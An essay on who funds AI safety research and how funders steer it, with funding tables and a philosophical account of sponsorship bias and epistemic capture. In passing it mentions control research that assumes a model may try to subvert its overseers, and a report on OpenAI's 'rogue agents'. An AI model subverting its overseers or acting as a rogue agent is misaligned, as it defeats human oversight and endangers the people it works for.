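# Research Prioritization and Epistemic Capture in the Funding of AI Safety

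## Who pays for AI safety research and how funders direct it

AI safety research is meant to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI). It includes technical work on AI systems, tests of what those systems can do, and policy research. Alignment is the branch that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. The field was tiny until recently. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a grant survey first published in 2023, cites an estimate of about $9 million for all spending on the field in 2017. In 2026 a single grantmaker expects to commit more than $1 billion.

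AI safety research includes several agendas, or lines of research, each with its own questions, methods and view of what would count as progress. Interpretability researchers try to understand how a model works internally. Control researchers assume that a model may try to subvert its overseers, and they design safeguards meant to work even if it does. Others build tests for dangerous abilities, and a smaller group works on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems.

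Nobody knows yet which AI safety research agendas will work. The harms that worry researchers most would come from systems more capable than today's, so researchers cannot just try a method and count the failures, and a method that succeeds on a current model may fail on a later one. People can even disagree about whether an agenda makes AI safer. One reader of the *Overview* objected in a comment that interpretability may raise the danger, since an AI product has to be somewhat controllable before it is useful. Funders therefore have to commit money before there is evidence of which agendas work. Steering is any deliberate influence by a funder on which agendas researchers pursue. Some steering is unavoidable because money is limited, and funding one agenda leaves less for others.

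### Where the money comes from

AI companies pay for safety research by employing their own safety staff. It is hard to say how much they spend, but the *Overview* estimates a total of $32 million a year for Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a small firm called Conjecture, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. The figure comes from guessing the size of each safety team, multiplying by a typical salary and doubling the result for overheads. The calculation put Anthropic's total staff at 164. Anthropic has since listed on the stock market at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, so the estimate is of little use for 2026, though it is of some use for 2023. Companies also make grants to outsiders. In late 2023, OpenAI and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft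 and OpenAI, each started a $10 million grant programme.

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest funder outside the AI companies. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures. AI safety is one of about a dozen causes it supports. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people for the field). In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million.

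The other foundations are much smaller, though some are growing fast. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a summer 2026 digest for grant seekers and prospective donors, lists these sums for AI safety.

| Funder | What it is | 2025 | Expected 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker, mainly with Moskovitz and Tuna's money | $400M | $1B |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to large donors | $60M | $350M |
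| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M |
| Macroscopic Ventures | Swiss nonprofit that also invests for profit | $30M | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Grant rounds with money from Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype | $35M | $30M |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt's science foundation | $10M | $20M |
| Five smaller funds | Mostly fast or small grants | about $20M | at least $30M |

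These figures are best guesses from public information, and they count some money twice because funders give to one another. The compiler got $400 million for Coefficient Giving by adding up public grants from two of its funds, which probably explains why the total differs from the $351 million above. The funders also have different priorities. Tallinn's include speed limits and off-switches for AI, while Macroscopic concentrates on misuse, cooperation between advanced AI systems, and the welfare of those systems.

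Governments pay for some AI safety research. Britain announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced models in April 2023, and the US National Science Foundation set aside $20 million for safety research over 2023 and 2024, including $5 million from Open Philanthropy. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, argues that philanthropy has to fill the gap until governments are ready to regulate, and that government safety institutes have had trouble keeping staff (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Little is known about funding in China. The group Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese safety papers in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025, but EconoTimes found no figures for how much money reaches independent researchers there (*China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear*, 2026).

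The largest sums have yet to arrive. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) values the OpenAI Foundation's 26 percent stake in OpenAI at about $130 billion. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. The company matched early hires' donations of shares three to one, and about half its staff take part in some form of donation matching. In October 2026 Anthropic also promised 5 percent of its shares to a public benefit fund, which would be worth $75 billion at its listing valuation.

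Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that the philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and employees total roughly $370 billion. If the holders give away 10 percent a year, that makes about $37 billion, which Berger rounds to $40 billion and compares to four or five Gates Foundations. The forecast covers every charitable cause, and nobody knows what fraction will reach AI safety. It also depends on the two companies' share prices. Ransohoff's annual figure approaches $100 billion if valuations double and donors give faster, and TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out that the model is just as sensitive to declines. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked other people in the field how likely a crash of 80 percent within two years might be, and one answered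 10 percent or somewhat more.

### How large is one funder's share?

Published estimates of Coefficient Giving's share of AI safety funding range from 30% to above 70%. Much of the spread comes from differences in what is counted as total funding. The *Overview* has enough data to show this for 2023, when Open Philanthropy spent $46 million on AI safety. Each row below divides that $46 million by a larger total than the row before.

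| What the total includes | Total | Open Philanthropy's share |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund | $80M | 57% |
| Academic research grants and individual donors | $93M | 49% |
| Safety teams at four companies | $125M | 37% |
| The two grant programmes from companies | $145M | 32% |

The lowest published figure, 30 to 40 percent of all tracked funding, comes from *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter essay of June 2026 that gives no calculation to support it. The essay does give a total of $336 million since 2017. The *Overview*, last updated in January 2025, gives the same total, taken from Open Philanthropy's public grants database. The bottom rows of the table suggest that 30 to 40 percent was about right for 2023 if company teams are counted. It is a poor guide to the present, since Coefficient Giving committed more than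 $336 million in 2025 alone. The essay also mistakenly gives $336 million as the funder's total for all causes since 2011, which is actually in the billions.

A second figure, about 60 percent of external funding, is based on the same $336 million. It appears in *Longtermist Funders*, a wiki page, and "external" seems to mean from outside the AI companies, because the page's table of funders omits company spending. The table lists Coefficient Giving at 55 percent, or $65 million a year out of a total of $120 million to $150 million. That percentage is right only near the bottom of the range, since $65 million is 43 percent of $150 million. A bigger problem is that Coefficient Giving's own count for 2024 is $168 million, more than the table's total for the entire field. Using that count and leaving everyone else's giving unchanged raises the share to somewhere between two thirds and three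 quarters. The comparison is a little unfair, since the funder's count includes security and fieldbuilding and the table may not.

The highest figure comes from a critic, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture who has spent years studying what she regards as an "AI doom" ecosystem of think tanks, nonprofits and futurists. In the funding map she published in October 2026, Coefficient Giving accounts for about 71 percent of the funding. Fortune (2025) described an earlier stage of her work, in which she documented hundreds of groups that promote strict regulation or moratoriums and traced more than $1 billion to a small circle of donors, including Moskovitz and Tallinn. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, cited this earlier work as evidence that public distrust of AI is manufactured.

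The 71 percent figure is a fairly good measure of how concentrated the philanthropy is, but it is not really a share of AI safety research, because the population it covers includes campaigners who do no research and excludes researchers employed by companies. The funder bulletin, which exists to help people find grants, gives a similar result for 2025. Coefficient Giving accounts for about 72 percent of the total for the bulletin's eleven funders, or just under 70 percent using its own lower figure. Based on the bulletin's expected sums for 2026, that share falls to about 56 percent. Coefficient Giving's budget more than doubles in that forecast, but Longview and Macroscopic grow faster still and the OpenAI Foundation starts from nothing.

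An organisation may depend on a single funder more or less than the field as a whole does. In late 2024 a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund estimated, in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities*, that Good Ventures supplied more than half of philanthropic funding for AI safety, but often 80 percent of the funding of a group it supported. Other groups have several funders. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that it had secured over $30 million in commitments in 2025 from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others.

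In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving's staff acknowledged that Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures hold a "concentrated share" of the philanthropic money, and asked other donors to correct the two funders' blind spots. They added that many of Coefficient Giving's top grantees want less than half of their funding to come from any single source, so it has sometimes offered to match other donors' gifts one for one.

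### The instruments of steering

Funding on this scale lets a funder influence what gets studied, most visibly through a request for proposals, which lists the topics the funder wants and invites researchers to apply. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in computing credits for safety research on open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. Its list of promising directions, which the company describes as deliberately non-exhaustive, includes whether safeguards survive retraining and how to estimate the worst that a model could do after release. These are good questions, and they are also the ones that the company, as a publisher of open-weight models, most needs answered. Foundations also use requests for proposals. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offers around $10 million for work on how countries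 other than the United States and China can help make AI safe, and it specifies what the foundation will not fund.

Coefficient Giving now relies less on open calls. One of its grantmakers explained the change in May 2026 in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post meant to attract job applicants. Staff still consider proposals and renew old grants. Increasingly, though, they look for a gap in the field, headhunt a founder for a project that would fill it, and help the founder start. In these cases the funder chooses the question before finding someone to work on it. Staff closed a request for proposals to free time for this work, and in September 2026 the organisation opened *Project Tailwind*, a public call for such founders.

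Few people make these funding decisions. A new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and a typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. The organisation says this makes grantmaking faster, which matters a lot when people in the field expect dramatic change within a few years. But it also means that fewer colleagues are in a position to object to a bad choice.

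Refusals direct research as much as grants do, and many are unrelated to the quality of the work. Good Ventures declines some opportunities that its own advisers consider outstanding. For instance, certain conservative AI policy groups may not suit it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommender guessed that organisations in the categories Good Ventures had dropped by late 2024 had access to only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money. By the same estimate, these organisations had to meet a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher than other applicants in the 2024 grant round.

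When a reader asked why groups that Coefficient Giving admires are still short of money, the grantmaker who wrote the May 2026 post gave four reasons, of which only the second is a judgement about the value of the research. The group may be holding out for other donors, or its additional spending may achieve too little for the money. The funder may also have given it a grant recently and have no time to reassess it, or the request may still be in a queue.

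The same post mentions "creative steering and reshaping" of proposals by the staff member who investigates them, so a project can change between the application and the grant. Staff also urge the groups they rate highest to come back with larger plans. The funder has another say at renewal, and a researcher on a two-year grant knows throughout who will judge the results.

*Who Funds the Watchdogs* illustrates the risk with Redwood Research, a nonprofit known for its work on control, whose reported revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. The essay concedes that a grant cycle may have ended. Open Philanthropy often made large grants that covered several years, which would produce the same pattern in a tax filing, and Redwood received $36 million from the renamed funder in November 2025. The drop shows that a nonprofit's income can be very uneven, but it is not evidence that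 anyone put pressure on Redwood.

Some funders provide computing power or money to buy it. Experiments on large models are expensive, and some may be possible only with a grant. The research group Epoch AI separately lists $600,000 from Coefficient Giving towards its computing budget in July 2026 in *Funders*, its list of donors. Cash lets researchers choose their own supplier. The credits from Thinking Machines Lab work only on Tinker, the company's service for retraining models, so they favour experiments that suit it. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offers computing power together with money and office space, and gives priority to people who will work in person at its hubs in San Francisco or Berlin.

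Only AI companies can grant access to their unreleased models. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models before release, has drawn its donors largely from outside the usual network, but it still depends on OpenAI and Anthropic for access, which no law requires them to give.

Funders also influence research through hiring and training. A salaried post can redirect a researcher for years, while a grant may cover a few months. Companies recruit through paid placements such as the Anthropic Residency, which cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) describes as lasting from six weeks to six months and aimed at established technical leaders. Foundations support people earlier in their careers. Coefficient Giving supports MATS, which pairs newcomers with expert mentors and reports that 80 percent of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security, some of them at AI companies.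 Choosing mentors therefore partly means choosing research agendas, since newcomers tend to learn the methods their mentors already use. Funding can also draw researchers away from companies. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to pay higher salaries, and it has said that many people now at the leading AI companies could do more good by starting their own projects.

The last instrument requires no action by the funder. Researchers who have not yet applied can see which projects won support, and some will choose their next topic accordingly. The founder of Coordinal Research, a small safety group, wrote in May 2026 that the field has "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them." Coefficient Giving had turned down his request for $1 million, so he is hardly neutral, and one case is weak evidence. Better evidence is hard to find because grants databases list successful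 proposals, not the ones researchers never wrote.

A conscientious funder could use every one of these instruments. Coefficient Giving admits that it was slow to recognize how much progress in AI had raised the value of technical safety work, and it has since used several of them to catch up. But any funder, even a conscientious one, could also use them in ways that deprive a promising agenda of money or give a researcher reason to keep quiet about an unwelcome result. Which of these uses are sound allocation?

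## What separates prioritization, bias, dependence and capture

Prioritization means steering research for reasons that bear on the field's goal, and changing course when those reasons turn out to be wrong. A funder can prioritize badly without doing anything illegitimate. If it backs an agenda that fails, it loses the money, but nobody has distorted any evidence and the funder can learn from the failure. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) lists several legitimate reasons for choosing what to fund, including how promising an approach is, whether it might cause harm, and whether a particular institution is well placed to fund it. It also advises funders to back some long shots.

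Critics usually accuse AI safety funders of biasing research, making researchers dependent, or capturing the field, all of which are worse than choosing poorly. These three charges are distinct, and evidence for one may not support another.

### From captured regulators to captured fields

The term "capture" comes from the study of regulation. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who defines regulatory capture as "the process through which special interests affect state intervention in any of its forms". This definition is too broad for "capture" to be much of an accusation, because it includes a patients' group that changes a health ministry's mind with good data. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) uses a narrower definition from Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, in which capture occurs when a regulator advances the interests of the industry it is supposed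 to regulate, or of another special interest, instead of the public interest.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that capture need not involve corruption. An official who hears from an industry's engineers every week and from the public once a year may come to see things as the engineers do. AI has all three features that, according to *Law Proofing the Future*, make capture more likely: rapid innovation, an industry that knows more than its regulator, and a few firms that hold most of the resources.

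The idea of regulatory capture does not transfer neatly to research. A regulator is supposed to have authority over an industry, so something has gone wrong if the industry controls the regulator. But a funder is supposed to have some say over what it pays for, so capture in research has to mean more than a funder getting its way, or every grant would count as capture.

"Epistemic capture", the capture of what a field studies or believes, has no settled definition, and writers on neighbouring problems use various terms. Carleton University's *Scientific Capture* is about corporate strategies, such as inflating the number of favourable publications and suppressing results that could hurt sales. *Science, the endless frontier of regulatory capture*, by Saltelli, Dankel and colleagues, examines European lobbyists who present themselves as upholders of science while working to change its methods.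 *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) uses "capture of the scientific agenda" to mean that once large AI infrastructure dominates science, work outside its agenda can become slower, less visible and harder to fund even if nobody prohibits it. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which proposes an institution to watch for AI systems escaping human control, warns of capture by any concentrated geographic or political interest and does not exempt philanthropists.

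Some of these writers are worried about false results and others about missing questions. Philosophers have done most of their work on false results.

### What is wrong with a biased study

Values influence good research as well as biased research, so finding a funder's values in a study is not enough to show that it is biased. Torsten Wilholt, a philosopher of science, explained why in *Bias and values in scientific research* (2009). Scientists have to decide how much evidence is enough to accept a claim, and that depends partly on how bad it would be to get the answer wrong. When they test a chemical, for example, they have to weigh the risk that a false alarm will deprive people of a useful product against the risk that a false reassurance will give them cancer, and the data cannot determine how. Philosophers call this the problem of inductive risk.

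One of Wilholt's examples is bisphenol A, a chemical in the plastics of food and drink cans that acts like the hormone estrogen. Reutlinger reports in *What is Epistemically Wrong with Research Affected by Sponsorship Bias?* that about 90 percent of publicly funded studies found significant effects at low doses, while no industry-funded study did. Industry researchers had used a strain of rat known to be insensitive to estrogens. In two of their studies, they also gave some rats DES, an estrogen already known to cause cancer, to check that the animals could react at all. The rats did not react, and the researchers left this check out of their published articles. Later industry studies did not include the check.

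Wilholt argues that the industry could not defend its choice of rats as a value judgement, for example by saying that plastics are so useful that it demands stronger evidence of harm. As Ohnesorge explains in *The Limits of Conventional Justification*, Wilholt defines bias as a breach of a research community's explicit or implicit standards in order to "increase the likelihood of arriving at a preferred result". These standards may be partly arbitrary, like the rule about which side of the road to drive on, but scientists need some shared standards to trust results they have not checked themselves.

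Ohnesorge objects that the standards themselves may serve industry. If everyone in a field follows a bad convention that a sponsor likes, nobody has breached a convention and Wilholt has no grounds to object. Ohnesorge would let scientists adopt conventions provisionally, but would have them replace each one as evidence about its performance comes in. Jon Leefmann has defended Wilholt against a rival empiricist account. According to *Public research and private knowledge* (Leefmann, Böttcher and colleagues, 2023), the conventionalist can better explain how financial power distorts otherwise helpful social practices. Both points seem right, but Ohnesorge's is more pressing for AI safety. Researchers in that field still disagree about how to test a model, so there may be few conventions to breach, and the companies that build the models are helping to write them.

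Reutlinger says a study has sponsorship bias if a financially interested sponsor paid for it and its outcome is significantly and systematically wrong in a direction that suits the sponsor's finances. He argues that such research is epistemically wrong because the researchers make false claims about how strongly their data support a hypothesis. In the bisphenol A example, the bias is in the claim that a study of those rats is good evidence that the chemical is safe, not in the rats themselves.

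Probability theory makes this precise. Let H be the hypothesis that low doses are harmless, E the finding of no effect, and K the background knowledge, including the fact that the rats are insensitive. The evidence supports H only if P(H | E, K), the probability of H given the finding and the background knowledge, is greater than P(H | K). By Bayes' theorem:

P(H | E, K) = P(H | K) × P(E | H, K) / P(E | K)

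Insensitive rats will probably show no effect whether or not the chemical is harmful, so P(E | H, K) and P(E | K) are both close to 1. The fraction is therefore close to 1 as well, and the probability of H barely changes. For example, suppose H starts at 50 percent. If the insensitive rats would show nothing 99 percent of the time when the chemical is harmless and 98 percent of the time when it is harmful, a finding of no effect raises H to 50.3 percent. If a sensitive strain of mouse would show nothing 95 percent of the time when the chemical is harmless but only 10 percent of the time when it is harmful, the same finding raises H to about 90 percent. An AI company could exploit this difference by paying for an insensitive test of its model. It could then truthfully report that the test found no dangerous abilities, but the result would be very weak evidence that the model has none.

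Reutlinger applies his account to two other kinds of case. In the first, the maker of Celebrex, an arthritis drug, sponsored a year-long study whose published results showed fewer side effects than older drugs. Those results covered only the first six months, and the advantage disappeared over the full year. In the second, Sheldon Sommers, a scientist paid by a tobacco industry council, testified that smoking does not cause lung cancer "in the scientific sense", arguing that a cause must be both necessary and sufficient for its effect, a test few causes in medicine would pass. In both cases the false claim is about how well the evidence supports the conclusion, and Reutlinger's account does not depend on whether anyone meant to deceive.

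The philosopher Daniel Steel argues that biased researchers can mislead without saying anything false. In a trial of the antidepressant Paxil, 11 of 93 patients on the drug had serious adverse effects, against 2 on a placebo, and the article called the drug "generally well tolerated". That description is true on one reading, since most patients had no serious trouble. Reutlinger replies that this is not a natural reading in a medical journal. He is probably right about Paxil, but his reply depends on the phrase having a natural reading, and a careful sponsor can avoid vague words.

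For AI safety, it makes sense to drop the word "financially" from Reutlinger's definition. A foundation may want a particular result because its founders have long believed it, and a false claim about evidence is false whether or not anyone profits from it.

### Is "industry bias" a bias at all?

Some philosophers would abandon the notion of industry bias. *The commercialization of the biomedical sciences* argues that industry money damages the integrity of a study through ordinary faults, such as a bad comparison drug, that can affect research with any source of funding. Calling the problem industry bias therefore doesn't identify what went wrong. Roig-Loscertales (2026), in *Is there a funding bias in biomedical research?*, supports this argument with the standard that the medical reviewers of the Cochrane Collaboration use for other biases, which requires identifying a mechanism that produces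 systematic error and then showing its effect empirically.

*Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* (Sismondo, 2021) summarizes a 2017 Cochrane review of 75 studies comparing more than 8,000 trials. Industry-funded trials were 1.27 times as likely as others to report favourable results on whether a treatment worked, and 1.34 times as likely to draw favourable conclusions. They did no worse on the usual checks of quality, and better on blinding (keeping people unaware of who receives which treatment). Sismondo concludes that funding biases the outcomes, mostly because companies and their contractors design, analyse and write up the trials. Roig-Loscertales reports a different mechanism, proposed by Manuela Fernández Pinto in 2023, in which sponsors create an unconscious predisposition in researchers to make choices that suit industry.

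We cannot tell from the numbers alone which of these accounts is right, and companies may simply pay for trials of drugs they already have good reason to think will work. The sceptics are right that knowing a company paid for a trial doesn't tell us how the results were distorted, if at all. The term "sponsorship bias" groups distortions by whom they favour, not by how they arise, much as "theft" covers both burglary and embezzlement. But company funding can still be a reason to look more closely at a trial.

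Bias is harder to identify in the choice of research questions. *The commercialization of the biomedical sciences* holds that a single project cannot have an epistemically incorrect agenda, and this seems right. A researcher who studies interpretability makes no error by not studying something else. The paper does allow that a whole field's agenda can be biased if the field fails to give an encompassing view of its subject. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), Lisa Bero, who studies industry influence on medicine, went further and described sponsors' influence on the research agenda as a source of bias in its own right. The two views are compatible if agenda bias is a property of fields. To show such bias, a critic needs evidence of what the field as a whole has neglected, not just one grantee's list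 of topics.

Agenda bias and sponsorship bias are faults in what researchers produce, whereas epistemic corruption is damage to the researchers themselves or to the institutions they work in. Biddle, Kidd and Leuschner (2017), in *Epistemic corruption and manufactured doubt*, argue that some criticism of climate science is corrupting because it creates conditions in which people develop epistemic vices. An epistemic vice is a lasting bad habit of inquiry, such as timidity about stating an unwelcome finding. Sismondo uses the term "epistemic corruption" for whole systems of knowledge that lose their integrity and stop supplying the trusted knowledge people expect of them. He allows that this can happen without a sponsor, for instance when modellers keep adjusting a weak model to fit the latest data. Corruption differs from capture because a field can become corrupt without anyone controlling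 it, and a funder could control what a field studies while every researcher in it remained scrupulous.

### A definition of epistemic capture

A funder has epistemically captured a field when three conditions hold together:

- Dependence: researchers in the field could not easily replace the funder's money, computing power or access.
- Unresponsiveness: the funder's influence on what they study or believe does not change with evidence about what would serve the field's goal.
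- Loss of correction: the field can no longer find and reverse the resulting errors without the funder's consent.

If researchers don't depend on a funder, what looks like capture may be ordinary dogma. In a field with dozens of funders, for example, nearly everyone might accept the same mistaken theory, and reviewers might reject any paper that disputes it. One foundation might be firmly committed to the theory, but researchers could easily give up its money and would then make the same mistake with another funder's. A new donor would not help them, because what they lack is better criticism.

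Scientists at a hypothetical secret government laboratory cannot do their work anywhere else, may not publish, and cannot appeal if the government cancels a project. The government does, however, drop designs when tests go against them and revive old ones when a new calculation looks good. The scientists' position is precarious, but they are not captured, because evidence still determines what they work on. The kind of evidence also matters, because a company that reacts quickly to evidence about its revenue may be unresponsive to evidence about harm. Some disagreements are not about evidence, so a funder that puts one harm ahead of another on moral grounds is not unresponsive for that reason alone.

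Bisphenol A research shows why the definition of capture should include loss of correction. The industry's researchers presumably needed its money, and the industry kept funding uninformative studies after critics had explained the problem with the strain of rat they used. But the industry never captured toxicology. Some publicly funded scientists had used the same strain, and they stopped. Among studies that did not use that strain, 94 of 98 government-funded ones found effects, while none of the 8 industry-funded ones did. The field could expose this substantial sponsorship bias because it had other sources of money.

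*Addressing Industry-Funded Research with Criteria for Objectivity* (2022) finds that transparency and reproducibility, the usual suggestions for correcting industry-funded research, have significant limitations as safeguards, and that effective criticism helps more in practice. A study using rats insensitive to the substance being tested, for example, is reproducible, but anyone who repeats it will get the same useless answer. Correcting it requires someone who can say it is the wrong study, has the money to do a better one, and won't lose their career for doing so.

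A field's output does not show whether it has been captured, since a captured field could publish a great deal in excellent journals. Bennett Holman's *What, Me Worry?* (2021) compares two bodies of work on industry money in science. Scholars of research policy, who count publications and citations, mostly approve of industry funding, while philosophers who study particular episodes mostly find it corrosive. A leading review from each side cites more than 100 works, but the two reviews share no sources.

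All three conditions are matters of degree, and a funder can capture a field on one question and not on others. None of them requires dishonesty or profit. Dependence alone is common and often harmless, but it makes researchers vulnerable. As *Signals in the Noise* observes, a philanthropist can withdraw money faster than an election can change a government.

### Symmetry and the freedom to publish

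In 2015 two makers of organic food, Clif Bar and Organic Valley, funded research on organic farming at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The journalist Tamar Haspel asked how this differed from Monsanto or Syngenta funding research on agricultural biotechnology. Hicks (2015), in *Industry-funded research and publishing independence*, paraphrases her point as a demand that both cases be judged the same way, whether as bad or as fine. For Hicks, the deeper question is how to tell when a funder's values influence research illegitimately, a version of what philosophers now call the new demarcation problem.

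Haspel compared two companies, but her question applies equally well to an advocacy group. An AI company would like to hear that its models are safe, and a group campaigning to halt AI development would like to hear that they are not, but neither wish is evidence. Both funders should face the same test, though the results may differ because the company may control access to an unreleased model, while the campaigners probably have nothing so hard to replace.

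In reply to Haspel, Brandon Horvath proposed that a funder's influence is legitimate if the researchers can publish findings unfavourable to it. Hicks accepts this test for the sake of argument and asks how an outsider could apply it. If a group has published something its funder disliked, that is good evidence that it is free to do so. If it hasn't, the funder may have blocked publication, the researchers may have designed their studies to please the funder, or the results may really have been favourable. An outsider might then need to see a legal document guaranteeing the group's independence. Journal paywalls are another obstacle, because a member of the public searching a group's work for unfavourable findings would have to pay around $30 for each paywalled article.

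The test is good at detecting suppression. Sismondo reports that antidepressant trials with positive results were much more likely to be published than trials with negative ones, which made the drugs look more effective than they are. A contract that let researchers publish whatever the results would have helped, if they had been willing to use it. A grantee with the legal right to publish may still expect their next application to fail if they do.

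But researchers cannot publish the results of a study that nobody paid them to do. Holman describes how industry can steer money away from research that would reveal economically damaging facts, and so prevent scientists and the public from learning something it would be in their interest to know. This could happen even if every researcher involved were completely free to publish. A test of freedom to publish would also miss the mechanism in Holman and Justin Bruner's *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017), in which industry funding biases a whole community without corrupting anyone in it. Freedom to publish is worth insisting on, but it doesn't prevent agenda bias, which affects the choice of questions to study. A fuller test would also cover whether a competent researcher could find money somewhere to study a question the funder would rather avoid.

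### Four invented cases

Suppose that one foundation funds all the research in one area of AI safety. Its staff are honest, publish their reasons, and have twice moved money away from an agenda they liked because the results were poor. Researchers are completely dependent on the foundation and may have no recourse if it is wrong, but it has not captured them, because it responds to evidence. This is prioritization, but it is fragile because it depends on the character of a few people who may leave, and on what evidence they see. An honest sole funder therefore has to pay for attempts to prove it wrong, because if it funds only work that accepts its main assumption, its staff will never see the results that would change their minds, however open-minded they are.

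A second funder is a company that sells an AI chatbot and gives universities generous grants to study how users can spot its mistakes. The work is useful, and the researchers may publish anything. But the company never funds research on whether it should have released the chatbot, and no evidence of harm would change that. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes a real parallel. Google, Facebook and Twitter funded or facilitated research on labels and other "nudges" that discourage people from sharing bad content, as part of a shift in attention from platform design to user behaviour. Freeborn and O'Connor (2025) call such research *Industrial Distraction* when it draws attention away from the company's own part in a harm. Whether it amounts to capture depends on whether anyone else studies the question the company won't fund. The company does little damage if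 a government or a foundation pays for that work. But if the work needs data that only the company holds, nobody else can do it, and the company has captured the field on that question.

A wealthy activist might be certain that advanced AI will be catastrophic, fund only researchers who are likely to agree, and refuse to change course whatever the evidence. Some of the resulting studies may well have sponsorship bias. But this is not capture if other funders, who think the danger is exaggerated or lies elsewhere, pay people to check those studies. The same would be true of an equally stubborn company with the same rivals. The funders do have to be independent, because five foundations that take advice from the same few people, or pass money to one another, may provide hardly more correction than one.

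Last, suppose that a large funder gives no instructions and would willingly fund dissent, but researchers don't know this. They look at past grants, guess what the funder likes, and quietly drop the projects they think it would reject. The founder of Coordinal Research described something like this pressure. Nobody has steered these researchers, since steering is deliberate. Fernández Pinto's unconscious predisposition would fit some of them, and her remedy, as Roig-Loscertales reports it, is to train scientists to notice such biases. But others may drop projects knowingly because they need the income, and training would not change that.

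This case can become capture even though the funder has done nothing wrong. The researchers depend on the money. The influence does not respond to evidence, because they are following a guess about the funder's tastes that may be years out of date, and the funder cannot revise an opinion it does not know they attribute to it. If no one else funds dissent, correction also fails, because the doubters keep quiet and the funder sees a field that appears to agree with it. Good intentions are not enough to break the pattern. Since researchers can see only the funder's grants, it would have to fund some prominent critics of its own views and then renew their funding.

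## Is a funder always entitled to choose the questions?

When critics accuse a funder of skewing a field, it can reply that choosing questions is simply what funders do. The full argument has four premises:

1. Money for research is limited, so someone has to choose which questions get it.
2. Choosing a question is not judging evidence.
3. Values may guide any choice that is not a judgement of evidence.
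4. Donors may spend their own money as they see fit.

If these claims are all true, a foundation that funds interpretability and refuses to fund agent foundations wrongs nobody, even if its only reason is that its founder finds interpretability more exciting. Critics could call the choice foolish, but not illegitimate. An AI company could use the same argument, with its shareholders' money in place of a donor's.

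### Why philosophers left the choice of questions alone

Much of the argument's plausibility comes from an old agreement among philosophers of science. *Science, Values, and the New Demarcation Problem* (Resnik and Elliott, 2023) recounts that most twentieth-century philosophers of science accepted what critics now call the value-free ideal, the view that moral, social and political values should not influence a scientist's judgement of whether the evidence supports a hypothesis.

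The name "value-free ideal" is a little misleading, because the ideal never excluded all values. Douglas, in *Values in Science*, explains that scientists could still judge a theory by "epistemic" values such as simplicity and scope, and could let social and ethical values decide which projects to undertake and which methods were morally acceptable. Max Weber had argued in 1904 that human culture is too complex to study without some prior idea of what is significant in it.

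The value-free ideal took its modern form in the 1950s, after Richard Rudner drew attention to the problem of inductive risk. Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists don't have to accept any hypothesis and can just report probabilities, but Rudner had already pointed out that someone must decide whether a probability is well enough supported. Isaac Levi held that scientists should apply the same rules of inference whatever the consequences. But according to Douglas, no philosopher of science ever contested the influence of values on what scientists choose to explore.

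Most philosophers of science have since abandoned the value-free ideal. Heather Douglas, one of its main critics, replaced it with a distinction between two roles for values. A value plays a direct role when it is the reason for a choice, as when a biologist studies butterflies because they are beautiful. It plays an indirect role when it only helps decide whether the evidence is strong enough, given the consequences of being wrong.

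One of Douglas's examples is a set of liver slides from rats given dioxin, a toxic pollutant, for two years. Toxicologists disagreed about which slides showed malignant changes. In Douglas's view, a toxicologist who thinks a missed cancer is worse than a false alarm may require less certainty before calling a doubtful slide malignant. But the toxicologist may not call it malignant because she wants the government to ban dioxin. In 2009 Douglas wrote, "Values are not evidence; wishing does not make it so." *Towards a direct role for values in the heart of science* quotes this passage to challenge her distinction.

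Douglas lets values play a direct role in choosing projects, so her proposal leaves funders as free as before to choose questions, while giving values a larger role in judging evidence.

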